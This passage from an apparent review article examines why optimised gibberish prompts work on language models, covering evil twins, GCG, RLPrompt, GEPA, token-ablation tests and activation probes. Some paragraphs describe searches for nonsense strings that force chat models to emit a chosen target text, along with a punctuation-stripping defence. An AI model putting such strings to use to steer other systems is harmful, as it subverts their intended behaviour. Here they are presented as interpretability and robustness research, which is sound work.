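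Many of the sampler's questions are readable but ask about something different from the original question. For "when did michigan last beat ohio state in columbus", it returned "when did rabbit hole episode of friends come out?", and the answer listed beside it is a date in 1998. The two-part objective may encourage this. A short answer adds little to the total, so a common type of question that makes any date fairly likely can score better than a rarer question that asks for the right date.

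### Other attempts to make the search produce English

Melamed and colleagues had similar difficulty with their evil twins. They tried starting GCG from GPT-4's readable guess at the original prompt instead of from arbitrary tokens. This gave a closer match on 90 of 100 prompts, so good prompts are easier to find near a sensible one. The results were still garbled, though. Penalising low fluency reduced the number of strange tokens, but the prompts found without the penalty matched more closely in 70% of cases. They also limited the vocabulary to tokens that appeared in a collection of English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000. The prompts then had fewer special characters and matched about as well as before.

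*The Safety Operator* (2026) describes the same problem in a search for text to add to a model's safety instructions. Without constraints, the search returned odd tokens and too much punctuation. The remedy was to use the model's own probabilities and start the search from text written by a person.

Zhou and Ou did get readable prompts from random starts, using a sampler that combines gradients with an acceptance rule. For translation into classical Chinese, the best of ten runs gave a Chinese prompt that means "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression." They used a very small model and a fixed opening phrase that made an instruction more likely to follow, so the task was easier than the one in BayesPrompt.

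Another of their experiments shows that a search can get stuck even with the prior. The program had to fill in the second-to-last line of a famous Chinese poem, starting its search from the poem's first line. A single run of the sampler never moved from that first line. Nine linked runs, some of which accepted bad edits more readily, found the correct line using the same cost function.

Zhou and Ou optimised prompts written by a language model and raised average accuracy on 24 short language tasks from 60.04% to 63.23%. On one task, however, accuracy dropped from 81% to 49% even though the total loss, which the search tries to minimise, fell by more than half. They optimised on only six examples per task and attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt suited those examples but not the task in general.

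### Letting a language model write the candidates

The newer optimisers that use a language model to write the candidates mostly avoid this problem. In *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), a language model reads the current text and its errors and writes a revision, and an acceptance rule like the one in BayesPrompt determines whether the revision is kept. This rule only compares how well the old and new texts fit the data. It has no fluency term and does not need one, because the language model already writes the candidates in ordinary language.

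GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the optimiser that Biddulph and Carroll used, works in a similar way. It runs a prompt on a few examples, then gives a language model the prompt, a record of what happened, the score and any written feedback. The model proposes a revised prompt, and GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates if it scores better than the old one on the same examples. GEPA picks its next starting point from the candidates that score best on at least one example, which helps to stop the search getting stuck on one idea.

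The resulting prompts are readable and much longer than the gibberish ones. One grew from a one-line request for a search query into a page of advice under headings, including instructions to look for missing information and to "avoid merely paraphrasing the original question". Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.23 to 54.85, and that of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.03 to 65.22. Retraining Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning raised its average to 48.91 and used about six times as many trial runs as GEPA.

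### Reinforcement learning can also produce readable prompts

*PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, as RLPrompt does, but its prompts come from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that reasons about the task before writing. The reward depends on output format and task success, not fluency. After 100 training steps, the prompt for film reviews was a plain instruction to classify the sentiment. After 1,200 steps, it also included two invented example reviews with their labels.

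PRL's prompts averaged 82.14% on seven classification datasets, compared with 75.59% and 78.31% for two sets of human-written instructions. Batorski and colleagues also tested the strings that RLPrompt had found for its own task model. These averaged 63.92% with five tokens and 59.26% with two, compared with 80.42% for PRL's prompts under the same scoring. Nobody had optimised RLPrompt's strings for the new model, so this is not a fair comparison of gibberish and English.

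PRL's prompts probably stay readable partly because its training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the prompt writer from moving far from its original behaviour. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this penalty makes the original model act as a prior. They also show that maximising reward alone makes a language model collapse towards a narrow set of outputs. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the ideal result of training with the penalty, which for a model that writes prompts is:

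P(prompt after training) is proportional to P(prompt before training) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the BayesPrompt formula, with exp(reward / β) in place of P(answer | prompt).

PRL sets β to 0.04. In the invented example above, the gibberish prompt's natural log-probability was 90 lower than the readable prompt's, so it would need 90 × 0.04 = 3.6 more points of reward to be equally probable after training. PRL's classification reward gives at most 2 points for the task model's output, one for a valid label and one for the correct label. Ideal training would therefore leave gibberish that unlikely less probable than the readable prompt, although real training only approximates this result.

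RLPrompt's training rewards randomness. This is mathematically the same as using a prior under which every string is equally likely, so English has no advantage.

### Gibberish from a readable start

A search can also produce gibberish because of how it edits its candidates, even when it starts from English. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, begin with readable solved examples and only delete tokens. Their program, PromptQuine, makes many copies of the prompt, deletes one to four tokens at random from each and keeps copying the versions that score best. For classification, it scores them with the same piecewise reward as RLPrompt. Most deletions damage the grammar, and the score doesn't penalise this, so the prompts become gibberish.

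On six classification datasets with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the shortened prompts averaged 77.5%, compared with 69.6% for the original examples. The best method in which a language model wrote the prompts reached 75.8%, and RLPrompt reached 67.5%. The lead over the prompts written by a language model is small, and Wang and colleagues found that their results vary with the layout of the examples, by as much as 14.3 percentage points on one dataset. Still, the experiment shows that gibberish prompts can perform about as well as readable ones on an instruction-tuned model.

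In a smaller test, shortening a well-known request for step-by-step reasoning to "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" raised InstructGPT's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%. A person can still guess what this prompt means, so it is much less strange than RLPrompt's strings.

### How much is due to the search, and how much to the model?

The prompts end up as gibberish mostly because of how the search works. GEPA and PRL find readable prompts that work well on instruction-tuned models, so these models do not need gibberish to perform well. When Deng and colleagues restricted their search to fluent prompts, it found prompts that did worse than their gibberish ones, but it also missed better readable prompts. Given PromptQuine's small lead, the best prompts for some tasks may still be slightly ungrammatical.

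The prior cannot explain why gibberish works once a search has found it. In the invented table, the gibberish prompt wins under the first objective because the task model gives the answer a high probability after that prompt, and the prior does not affect this probability. If a model responded only to grammatical requests, it would give the answer a low probability after every gibberish string, however many there were.

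## Which parts of a gibberish prompt do the work?

Researchers can find out which tokens in a gibberish prompt affect the output by deleting, replacing and rearranging them. Most of this work uses evil twins, which are gibberish prompts built to produce nearly the same output as an ordinary prompt. The last token in these prompts usually has the largest effect. Some of the other tokens are recognisably related to the output, and some have no effect.

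### Building an evil twin

Melamed and colleagues built each twin from 100 responses to an ordinary prompt, using the token-swapping search GCG to look for:

the prompt p that maximises log P(response 1 | p) + … + log P(response 100 | p)

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process." and the model Vicuna-7B, this search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a KL divergence of 4.4 from the original. The twin keeps the word "stars" and has fragments that resemble "production" and "effect", but it has no word like "describe". For some prompts, the search never reached a low divergence.

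The most detailed tests of such strings are in *Evil twins are not that evil*, first posted in December 2024. The researchers took Wikipedia passages, averaging 39 tokens, and had Pythia-6.9B, a base model with 6.9 billion parameters, continue each one. They always used the most probable next token, so each passage had exactly one continuation, averaging 8.4 tokens. They then searched for a ten-token string that produced the same continuation, word for word. After discarding failed searches and passages the model seemed to have memorised, they had 208 gibberish prompts.

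The example below shows one of them, along with the end of the passage it replaced. The question mark stands for a character that is hard to display.

| Prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia passage (last ten tokens) | Robert Humanick of Slant Magazine wrote, " |
| Gibberish prompt | pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat? embry " |

After both prompts, Pythia wrote "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

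Unlike the twins of Melamed and colleagues, these twins only have to reproduce one continuation exactly, and the probabilities of other continuations can change. A token therefore counts as useless in these tests if deleting it leaves the most probable token the same at every step, even if the probabilities change.

### Deleting tokens

The researchers first deleted tokens one at a time. If a deletion left the continuation unchanged, they kept the shorter prompt and tried again. They stopped when deleting any remaining token changed the continuation.

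This procedure shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Across all 208 prompts, it removed about one token in five. In the film example, the removable tokens included "proper", "SP" and "184".

These useless tokens are probably there because the search has a fixed number of positions to fill. When the researchers allowed more than ten tokens, the search only added more useless ones. With fewer than ten, it usually failed to find the continuation.

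Digits, punctuation, bits of code and other non-words made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but 24.1% of the tokens that were kept. Common function words such as "the", "was" and "for" were also typical of the deleted tokens, while words like "British", "King" and "remained" were more typical of those kept. So part of what makes these prompts look like gibberish has no effect on the output.

### The last token

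The procedure almost never deleted the last token, which is also often the easiest to understand because it leads naturally into the continuation. One prompt ends in "they", and Pythia continued with "attack the body's own tissues." The film prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, as the original passage does, and the continuation reads like a quotation from a review.

To test this more generally, the researchers counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the Pile, the text used to train Pythia. Most pairs inside the gibberish prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was typically about as common as a pair in ordinary text.

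In a left-to-right model, the last token of the prompt comes immediately before the first token of the output, so it is unsurprising that the two need to fit together. The last token also matters in masked models, which read in both directions. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) tested five-token AutoPrompt prompts for completing facts. With BERT, deleting the last token reduced accuracy much more than deleting an earlier one. That token was next to the blank BERT had to fill, so closeness to the output may explain the effect in both kinds of model.

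### Replacing tokens

Some tokens that cannot be deleted can still be replaced. *Evil twins are not that evil* took the shortened prompts and replaced each token in turn with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. It compared the new continuation with the old one using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. Identical texts score 1.

For 76.4% of the prompt tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 303, but the median was 15, so a minority of tokens had a very large number. The last token could almost never be replaced without changing the continuation drastically.

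The researchers used this difference to separate filler tokens from keyword tokens. A filler token has many working substitutes, often unrelated to each other in meaning, while a keyword token has only a few, which tend to be related. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland" and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". The relation was often loose, as when "then" replaced "before", or "leaving" replaced "forming". The two groups have no sharp boundary, but the researchers used 50 substitutes as a dividing line in their examples. By that measure, 34% of word-like tokens and 55% of non-words were fillers.

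One shortened prompt reads "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides", and Pythia continued it with "to sell it to pay off her debts." When the researchers replaced "creditors" with brackets, the continuation became "to take a break from her work and go for a walk." The debts therefore seem to come from "creditors". A person could probably have guessed this, and also that "it" refers to the painting.

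Only a small share of other tokens can replace a filler token. On average, 303 of 10,000 common tokens worked as substitutes, or about 3%. The substitutes that worked most often were word fragments, numbers and names such as "Moore", "Brown" and "Smith". The researchers suggest that some prompts need a number or a surname, but not a specific one. If so, some fillers have a very general meaning.

### Can people tell which tokens matter?

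The four authors also labelled tokens as important or unimportant after seeing the prompt and the continuation. Tokens they considered important had a median of 2 working substitutes. For unimportant tokens, the median is 15 in the paper's main text and 35 in its detailed results. Either way, the labels match the replacement test fairly well.

All four agreed on 63.3% of the tokens in a sample of 50, and at least three agreed on 89.8%. If each person had labelled tokens by tossing a coin, these figures would have been 12.5% and 62.5%. The agreement is well above chance, but the labellers were experts who were studying these prompts and already knew the output. The exercise shows that people can partly explain a gibberish prompt afterwards, but not that they could look at a new one and predict what it will do.

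### Do the other tokens really have so little effect?

Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in a prompt, one at a time, with a special token that stands for an unknown word. This generally changed the output more for twins than for ordinary prompts. In the twins for Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, very few tokens could be replaced without any effect. The researchers had expected that a few tokens related to the original prompt drove the output and that the model could ignore the rest.

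This result does not necessarily contradict the deletion test, because the KL divergence increases whenever the probabilities of the responses change, while the deletion test only detects a change in the model's most probable continuation. Replacing a token with an unknown word also differs from deleting it, since the replacement can have its own effect.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found similar fragility in 20-token gibberish prompts for the instruction-tuned models Vicuna and LLaMA 2 Chat. They counted a prompt as successful if the output contained a chosen target text. Deleting or replacing a single token caused more than 70% of the successful prompts to fail, and changing two or more caused over 90% to fail.

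On average, only about two of the 20 tokens also appeared in the target text, and prompts with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. Some of the other tokens were related to the target less directly. Prompts for sentences from Wikipedia often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although these words never appeared in the targets. One prompt for a sentence about Hennepin Avenue in Minneapolis contained "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota", which indicate the type of source, the kind of thing described and the place.

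### When changing one word changes one word of the output

If the tokens in a gibberish prompt have separate meanings, changing one should sometimes change the matching part of the output. *Evil twins are not that evil* gives several examples. The prompt "crossesFootnote Several panels accidentally have feather 517 chant collectively" made Pythia write ", as if they were a single bird." Replacing "Several" with "Accordingly" didn't change the output, but replacing "feather" with "bands" changed only the last word, from "bird" to "band".

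In another prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada" in the output. This example is more informative than the one with "bands" because the model could not have produced "Canada" by copying the new word from the prompt. It had to use what it had learned about Toronto.

About 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. For these cases, the researchers used word embeddings to compare the new output word with the old one. The new word was closer in meaning than the old one to the replacement prompt token in 59% of cases, and to the original prompt token in 48%. Both figures should be around 50% if meaning played no part, so the output had a modest tendency to follow the meaning of the replacement. This result covers only the one-word changes, and most replacements changed the continuation much more.

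### Shuffling tokens

The order of the tokens before the last one also seems to matter, which suggests that a gibberish prompt is more than a set of keywords followed by a suitable last token. The researchers shuffled each shortened prompt ten times. When they shuffled every token, the continuations had an average BLEU score of 0.03 against the original. When they left the last token in place and shuffled the rest, the average was still only 0.06.

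Keeping the last token in place gave a small but statistically significant improvement, though both scores are very low. If the model treated the earlier tokens as an unordered "bag of words", shuffling them while keeping the last token in place would not change the continuation, and BLEU would be 1. The order of the earlier tokens must therefore matter too.

One reason may be that shuffling breaks up short sequences that belong together, such as the pieces of a single word. Of the pairs of neighbouring tokens in the prompts that also occur together in the Pile in at least one order, 60.5% were in the more common order. This is some evidence that gibberish prompts contain small pieces of natural word order, even though they have no overall grammar.

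However, BLEU probably exaggerates how much the meaning changes. In the replacement test, one continuation changed from "skills to protect herself and others" to "skills to protect the user from harm", which scored only 0.15 although the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. Some shuffled prompts may therefore have produced continuations on the same topic in different words. The shuffling test shows that a bag of words can't explain the exact continuation, though it might still explain much of the subject.

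Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested meaning more directly by asking questions about a passage. They shuffled the words of each passage, inserted exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens to search for a string from which two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could reconstruct the original. The table shows the two models' average accuracy on the questions.

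| Version of the passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 74% |
| Shuffled words | 48% | 16% |
| Gibberish found by the search | 90% | 31% |

With only the shuffled words, the models answered about half of the factual questions, so a list of keywords preserves a good deal of information. The strings found by the search were also unreadable, but they worked almost as well as the originals on facts. They did much worse on maths problems, where it matters which number belongs to which object. The search could change the words as well as their order, so the improvement over shuffled words does not come from word order alone. The search was also designed to make the original passage recoverable, which favours keeping meaningful words more than a search for an evil twin does.

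### The same tests on ordinary text

*Evil twins are not that evil* repeated its tests on the original Wikipedia passages to see whether ordinary text behaves the same way. If it did, gibberish prompts would be less mysterious.

They could shorten more than 99.5% of the passages without changing the continuation, and removed 61% of the tokens on average. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and Pythia continued with "of which would come from the Treasury." The passage no longer made sense without the words "the Government for", but Pythia continued it the same way. Many other shortened passages looked like lists of words or telegrams.

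In 95% of these long passages, at least one of the last ten tokens could be deleted, though most of the deleted tokens may have come from the start, where they might be irrelevant to what comes next. The last token was again the hardest to delete, even more so than in the gibberish prompts. The passages also contained filler and keyword tokens. Shuffling the shortened passages gave BLEU scores of 0.02, or 0.03 when the last token stayed in place, about as low as for the gibberish prompts.

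These similarities suggest that gibberish prompts work through the same processing as readable ones. With both kinds of prompt, Pythia's next few words often depend on the last token and a limited number of earlier ones. A search can therefore produce gibberish by finding tokens that have the right influence on the output, without making the rest of the string grammatical.

This does not mean the model ignores 61% of what it reads. The continuations were short, and a person could also guess many of them from part of the passage. Deleting tokens may also have changed the probabilities of other continuations, which the test did not measure. The passages were encyclopedia text with no requests in them. In an instruction such as "Name two ways to aerate soil", removing "two" would change what counts as a good answer.

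The kinds of words that can be deleted may also depend on the prompt. In the Wikipedia passages, the tokens most typical of deletion were all function words and punctuation. By contrast, *DiffuMask* (2026), which describes a method for shortening prompts, reports that the mix of nouns, verbs and other word types among the deleted words closely matched the mix in the full prompts. This sample was small, with ten prompts from three datasets, but it is a reason not to assume that models can always do without function words.

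### Punctuation and nouns

Counting which tokens can go does not show how much the remaining ones matter. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, measured this with an influence score:

influence of a token = KL divergence between the full prompt and the prompt without that token

The researchers built evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories. Its vocabulary consists of whole words, so its twins contain no word fragments and are easier to analyse.

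The following table gives the three highest scores in two pairs of prompts, the first for Pythia-1.4B and the second for the story model.

| Prompt | Highest influence scores |
|---|---|
| Construct a web address for a book recommendation website. | full stop 4.00, "Construct" 2.04, "book" 1.74 |
| Its twin, which ends "Yorker OKnote?)." | "?)." 3.68, "URL" 2.65, a colon with two asterisks 0.77 |
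| Tom was nice and they played together in the grass. | full stop 14.80, "Tom" 7.65, "played" 2.13 |
| Its twin, which ends "waved glanced dancers." | full stop 16.23, "Bee" 2.75, "dancers" 0.74 |

One token generally had much more influence than the rest, and the scores fell quickly after it, in both ordinary prompts and twins. The top-scoring token was most often punctuation in the base models and a noun in the other models.

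Some influential words are easy to explain. "URL" is another term for a web address, so it preserves a central part of the first prompt. The story model's twin is harder to explain. It shares the word "Tom" with the original sentence, but "Tom" scores at most 0.74 in the twin and 7.65 in the original, so the same word can have very different effects in the two prompts.

Punctuation probably scores high largely because it usually comes at the end of the prompt. If the full stop after "grass" is missing, the model is likely to finish the sentence before it starts a new one. Every response that begins with a new sentence then becomes much less probable, so the full stop gets a high score even if the story goes on in much the same way. The score measures how much the output changes, which can include changes that have little to do with the content.

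Cherepanova and Zou also report that removing all punctuation caused 97% of their gibberish prompts to fail, and they suggest this as a simple defence. Most of their prompts for LLaMA 2 contained punctuation, often a lot of it, so this test usually removed several tokens at once. Changing any two tokens caused over 90% to fail, so the result does not show that punctuation matters more than other tokens.

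### Rare tokens

Evil twins also contain more rare tokens than ordinary prompts do. In ordinary English, a few words such as "the" and "and" appear very often and most words appear rarely. Melamed and colleagues measured how far the twins depart from this pattern using normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = entropy of the token frequencies / entropy if every token were equally frequent

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the token frequencies are spread, so a score of 1 means that every token in the collection appears equally often. In a collection with only four different tokens, the score is 1 if each makes up a quarter of the text, and about 0.68 if one makes up 70% and the others 10% each.

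For the story model, the score was 0.90 for the twins and 0.71 for the original prompts. For Pythia-1.4B, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. The researchers also compared the tokens with each model's training text and found that the twins relied more on tokens that are rare in that text.

They suggest that the model may have learned less about rare tokens during training, and that this gives those tokens a stronger effect during the search. They did not test this, and there is a simpler explanation. Most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, and the search does not favour common ones, so rare tokens would appear often in the twins even if they had no special effect.

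The twins are not random, however. In a study of gibberish prompts on LLaMA 2, Cherepanova and Zou measured how uncertain each token is given the one before it. This uncertainty was 13.08 for gibberish prompts, 13.35 for random tokens and 12.06 for natural prompts. By this measure, gibberish prompts have slightly more structure than random strings but much less than ordinary language.

### Are gibberish prompts more sensitive to word order than ordinary ones?

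Shuffling usually harms gibberish prompts, but researchers have reached different conclusions about whether it harms them more than ordinary prompts. Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* that it does. They used RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the CommitmentBank dataset, shuffling reduced accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2% with AutoPrompt's prompts, but only from 95.1% to 92.7% with a hand-written prompt.

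We can learn little about ordinary word order from this comparison. The hand-written prompt had no words to shuffle, only a question mark, a vertical bar and a comma placed around the two sentences. Ishibashi and colleagues had also retrained RoBERTa on 200 examples with this prompt, whereas they left the model unchanged for AutoPrompt. The retrained model still reached 94.6% accuracy when they deleted all three marks, so it hardly depended on the prompt. On a second dataset, shuffling reduced accuracy by about a tenth for both kinds of prompt, but AutoPrompt had started at only 37.7%, not much better than guessing among three answers.

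Rakotonirina and colleagues found that order had an even larger effect on AutoPrompt's prompts for completing facts. When the search had used a single model, the shuffled prompts kept between 23% and 36% of their original accuracy. With BERT, for instance, accuracy fell from about 50% to 11.5%. But the test did not include shuffled hand-written prompts, so it cannot show whether AutoPrompt's prompts are more sensitive to order than hand-written ones.

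Melamed and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with their optimised twins more directly. They shuffled both prompts in each pair, measured how much each one's output changed, and counted how often the twin's output changed more. Some searches for twins started from arbitrary tokens and others from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.

| Model | Start of the search | Pairs in which the ordinary prompt was more sensitive |
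|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes | Arbitrary tokens | 100% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-4's guess | 97% |
| Gemma-2B, instruction-tuned | Arbitrary tokens | 63% |
| Gemma-2B, instruction-tuned | GPT-4's guess | 84% |
| Vicuna-7B | Arbitrary tokens | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4's guess | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | GPT-4's guess | 25% |

The answer depends on the model. For the base models, Pythia and Phi-2, the ordinary prompts were almost always more sensitive. The results for the instruction-tuned models were mixed. Instruction tuning may help a model recognise a request even when its words are out of order, which would make ordinary prompts more robust. But the models also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot confirm that explanation.

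The results for Pythia fit reasonably well with those in *Evil twins are not that evil*, where shuffled gibberish kept slightly more of the original continuation than shuffled Wikipedia text did. Ishibashi and colleagues' finding therefore does not hold in general. How much order matters in a gibberish prompt may also depend on how the search was run. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that prompts found with both BERT and T5 worked better on other models and were somewhat less sensitive to order than those found with BERT alone.

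### Results on other models

*Evil twins are not that evil* repeats its main tests on five more models. The table shows how often a prompt could be shortened without changing the continuation, and the average number of tokens removed across all prompts, including those that could not be shortened. The 1.9 figure for Pythia-6.9B follows from the results above.

| Model | Gibberish prompts tested | Gibberish prompts shortened | Tokens removed, of 10 | Ordinary prompts shortened | Tokens removed, of about 39 |
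|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 1.2 | 99% | 21.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | 1.9 | over 99% | 23.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 2.9 | 100% | 23.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 1.2 | 100% | 23.4 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 1.2 | 100% | 24.0 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.4 | 92% | 21.4 |

OLMo-7B-Instruct was the only instruction-tuned model in the group. Just 27% of its gibberish prompts contained a token that could be removed, compared with 60% for the base model of the same size. Its ordinary prompts were still easy to shorten, so it was not more sensitive to missing tokens in general. It may be harder to make an instruction-tuned model continue encyclopedia text, so a successful prompt might need all ten tokens, but one such model and 104 prompts are too few to confirm this.

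The finding that many tokens in a gibberish prompt have no effect may therefore apply less well to chat models, the kind most people use. The largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters, and the influence scores come from models with at most 3 billion. The time and computing power needed to find each prompt limited both studies.

The results also come from a narrow range of search methods, since the evil twins all came from versions of one gradient-guided search and AutoPrompt works similarly. The researchers expect their conclusions to hold for other methods but have not tested this. None of these experiments used prompts found by reinforcement learning, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", so they do not show which of its five tokens made GPT-2-xl rewrite a review.

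## What happens inside the model when it reads gibberish?

A model can produce nearly the same output from a gibberish prompt as from an ordinary one, but it might still process the two differently. Researchers have tested this by recording the numbers the model computes between input and output.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately using thousands of small units called neurons. The numbers a layer produces for a token are called that token's activations. In a left-to-right model, the last token's activations at the final layer determine the probabilities of the next token.

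### Different prompts activate different neurons

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human-written prompts, prompts found by AutoPrompt, and soft prompts made of five vectors on two base models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. A human-written prompt for this task puts "belongs to the continent of" after the place's name. For OPT-1.3b, AutoPrompt found "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" instead. The study used only tasks on which at least one prompt of each kind was right more than 10% of the time, which left 21 tasks for OPT-350m and 24 for OPT-1.3b.

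The table's attention column gives the share of tokens needed to account for 90% of the model's attention. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so lower entropy means the model is more confident.

| Model | Prompt | Correct answers | Perplexity | Attention | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | Human-written | 29.5% | 600 | 34.4% | 5.0 |
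| OPT-350m | Gibberish | 43.4% | 40,900 | 30.0% | 4.3 |
| OPT-350m | Soft | 54.9% | – | 23.2% | 2.1 |
| OPT-1.3b | Human-written | 28.8% | 400 | 30.8% | 4.7 |
| OPT-1.3b | Gibberish | 46.1% | 30,300 | 28.7% | 3.9 |
| OPT-1.3b | Soft | 58.0% | – | 29.4% | 2.1 |

With gibberish prompts, both models were more accurate and somewhat more confident than with human-written ones. They also concentrated their attention on slightly fewer tokens. In OPT-1.3b, however, that difference was only about two percentage points, while individual prompts ranged from about 17% to over 80%.

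The neurons differed more clearly. Kervadec and colleagues counted a neuron as active for a prompt if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects they tried, such as different places. They then compared pairs of prompts for the same task:

overlap = neurons active for both prompts / neurons active for at least one

If two prompts each activate 100 neurons and share 35 of them, they activate 165 different neurons in total, so their overlap is 35/165, or 21%. Prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33% to 66% on average, and prompts of different kinds by 13% to 26%.

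Overlap in activated neurons was also a poor predictor of whether a human-written prompt and a gibberish prompt would give the same answer. For OPT-350m, the correlation between overlap and giving the same answer was 0.66 among pairs of human-written prompts, but 0.01 when one prompt in the pair was gibberish. For OPT-1.3b, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.13.

The researchers looked for neurons that were often active for one kind of prompt, rarely active for the other two, and influential on the output. To find out what these neurons respond to, they ran Wikipedia text through the model and listed the tokens that activated each neuron most strongly. In OPT-350m, the neurons typical of human-written prompts responded to words like "why", "noticed" and "really". Those typical of gibberish prompts responded to many programming terms, such as "iterator", "json" and "filename". The researchers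 suggested that "only natural language prompts recruit a genuinely linguistic circuit".

This is weak evidence for a separate circuit. Only four neurons in each model met the conditions for gibberish prompts, and the conditions select for neurons that respond to the prompts differently. Gibberish prompts also often contain symbols and code, such as the equals sign in the Antarctica prompt, so a neuron that responds to code may just be responding to those tokens. In OPT-1.3b, the neurons typical of gibberish also responded to ordinary words, including "early", "complex" and "monitor".

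Another weakness of the comparison is that some of the difference in activations probably reflects differences in the model's answers. Gibberish prompts led to correct answers about one and a half times as often as human-written ones, so the two kinds must often have produced different answers.

### Separating gibberish from ordinary prompts with a probe

Evil twins make a better comparison because each one produces nearly the same output as a particular ordinary prompt. Melamed and colleagues used them to look inside the 17 open models and the small story model in which they had measured each token's influence. They kept only pairs of twin and ordinary prompt with a KL divergence of at most 10, which left between 532 and 1,156 pairs for each open model and 2,043 for the story model.

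They then trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell from a model's activations which kind of prompt it has received. The procedure at each layer was:

1. Record the last token's activations for every ordinary prompt and every twin. These form a list of numbers, each of which is a feature.
2. For each feature, subtract its average value over the twins from its average value over the ordinary prompts.
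3. Keep only the features with the largest differences and train the classifier on those.

For example, a feature that averages 0.9 for ordinary prompts and 0.2 for twins has a difference of 0.7, so it is more useful for telling them apart than a feature that averages 0.5 for both.

Melamed and colleagues describe the probes' accuracy as high, even with few features, and give the results as graphs. Kervadec and colleagues had found something similar in the OPT models. They trained classifiers on prompts for some tasks and tested them on prompts for others, so the classifiers could not rely on subject matter. At every layer, the classifiers scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, using about 0.5% of the available neurons. Gibberish was generally harder to separate from human-written prompts than from soft prompts, so by this measure it is closer to human-written text.

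### What might the probe be detecting?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under fairly general assumptions, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. One of its experiments used English-to-French translation prompts that differed only in the separator before the answer, such as an arrow or a colon. The prompts led to the same translation, but the activations at the separator differed at every layer tested in all three models.

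A successful probe requires more than this, because it has to find a difference that is consistent across many pairs of prompts. But the twins differ from ordinary prompts in several consistent ways that have little to do with how the model works out its answer. They contain more rare tokens, and many end in strange punctuation. The twin of "At around 10:30 a.m.," for example, ends in a dollar sign, a closing bracket and a comma. The probe reads only the last token's activations, so an odd ending could be enough for it to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

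Prompt length is another possible clue. In the two published examples from the story model, the ordinary prompts have 11 tokens and the twins have 20. If most twins are longer than the ordinary prompts, a probe could do well by detecting roughly how many tokens the model has read.

As a check, Melamed and colleagues also trained probes to separate ordinary prompts from other ordinary prompts and, separately, from what they call "randomly generated prompts". In both cases, the probes did little better than guessing. The first result is reassuring because it means the method does not find differences between every pair of prompt groups.

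The second result is hard to interpret because the paper does not explain how the random prompts were made. If they were strings of random tokens, they would also have had rare tokens and odd endings, so a probe relying on those features should have easily separated them from English. Its failure would then suggest that the twins have some internal property that random strings lack. If they were randomly chosen pieces of normal text, the near-chance accuracy would be unsurprising, and rare tokens or odd endings could still be the explanation. A clearer test would use random tokens with the same length, rarity and final punctuation as the twins.

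### Removing the features that separate the prompts

A probe can use a feature that has no effect on the model's output. Melamed and colleagues therefore zeroed the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt, one layer at a time, and ran the rest of the model. They measured overlap as the percentage of the ten most probable next tokens that stayed the same after the change.

They expected this to disrupt the twins more than the ordinary prompts, because a separate mechanism for handling gibberish would probably need those features. Removing them affected the output much more than removing random features did, but in most layers the effect was about the same for both kinds of prompt. *Intriguing properties of language models*, the George Washington University research group's own summary, concludes that the evidence does not support a simple "optimized-prompt subspace", a set of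 features that alone explains why the prompts work.

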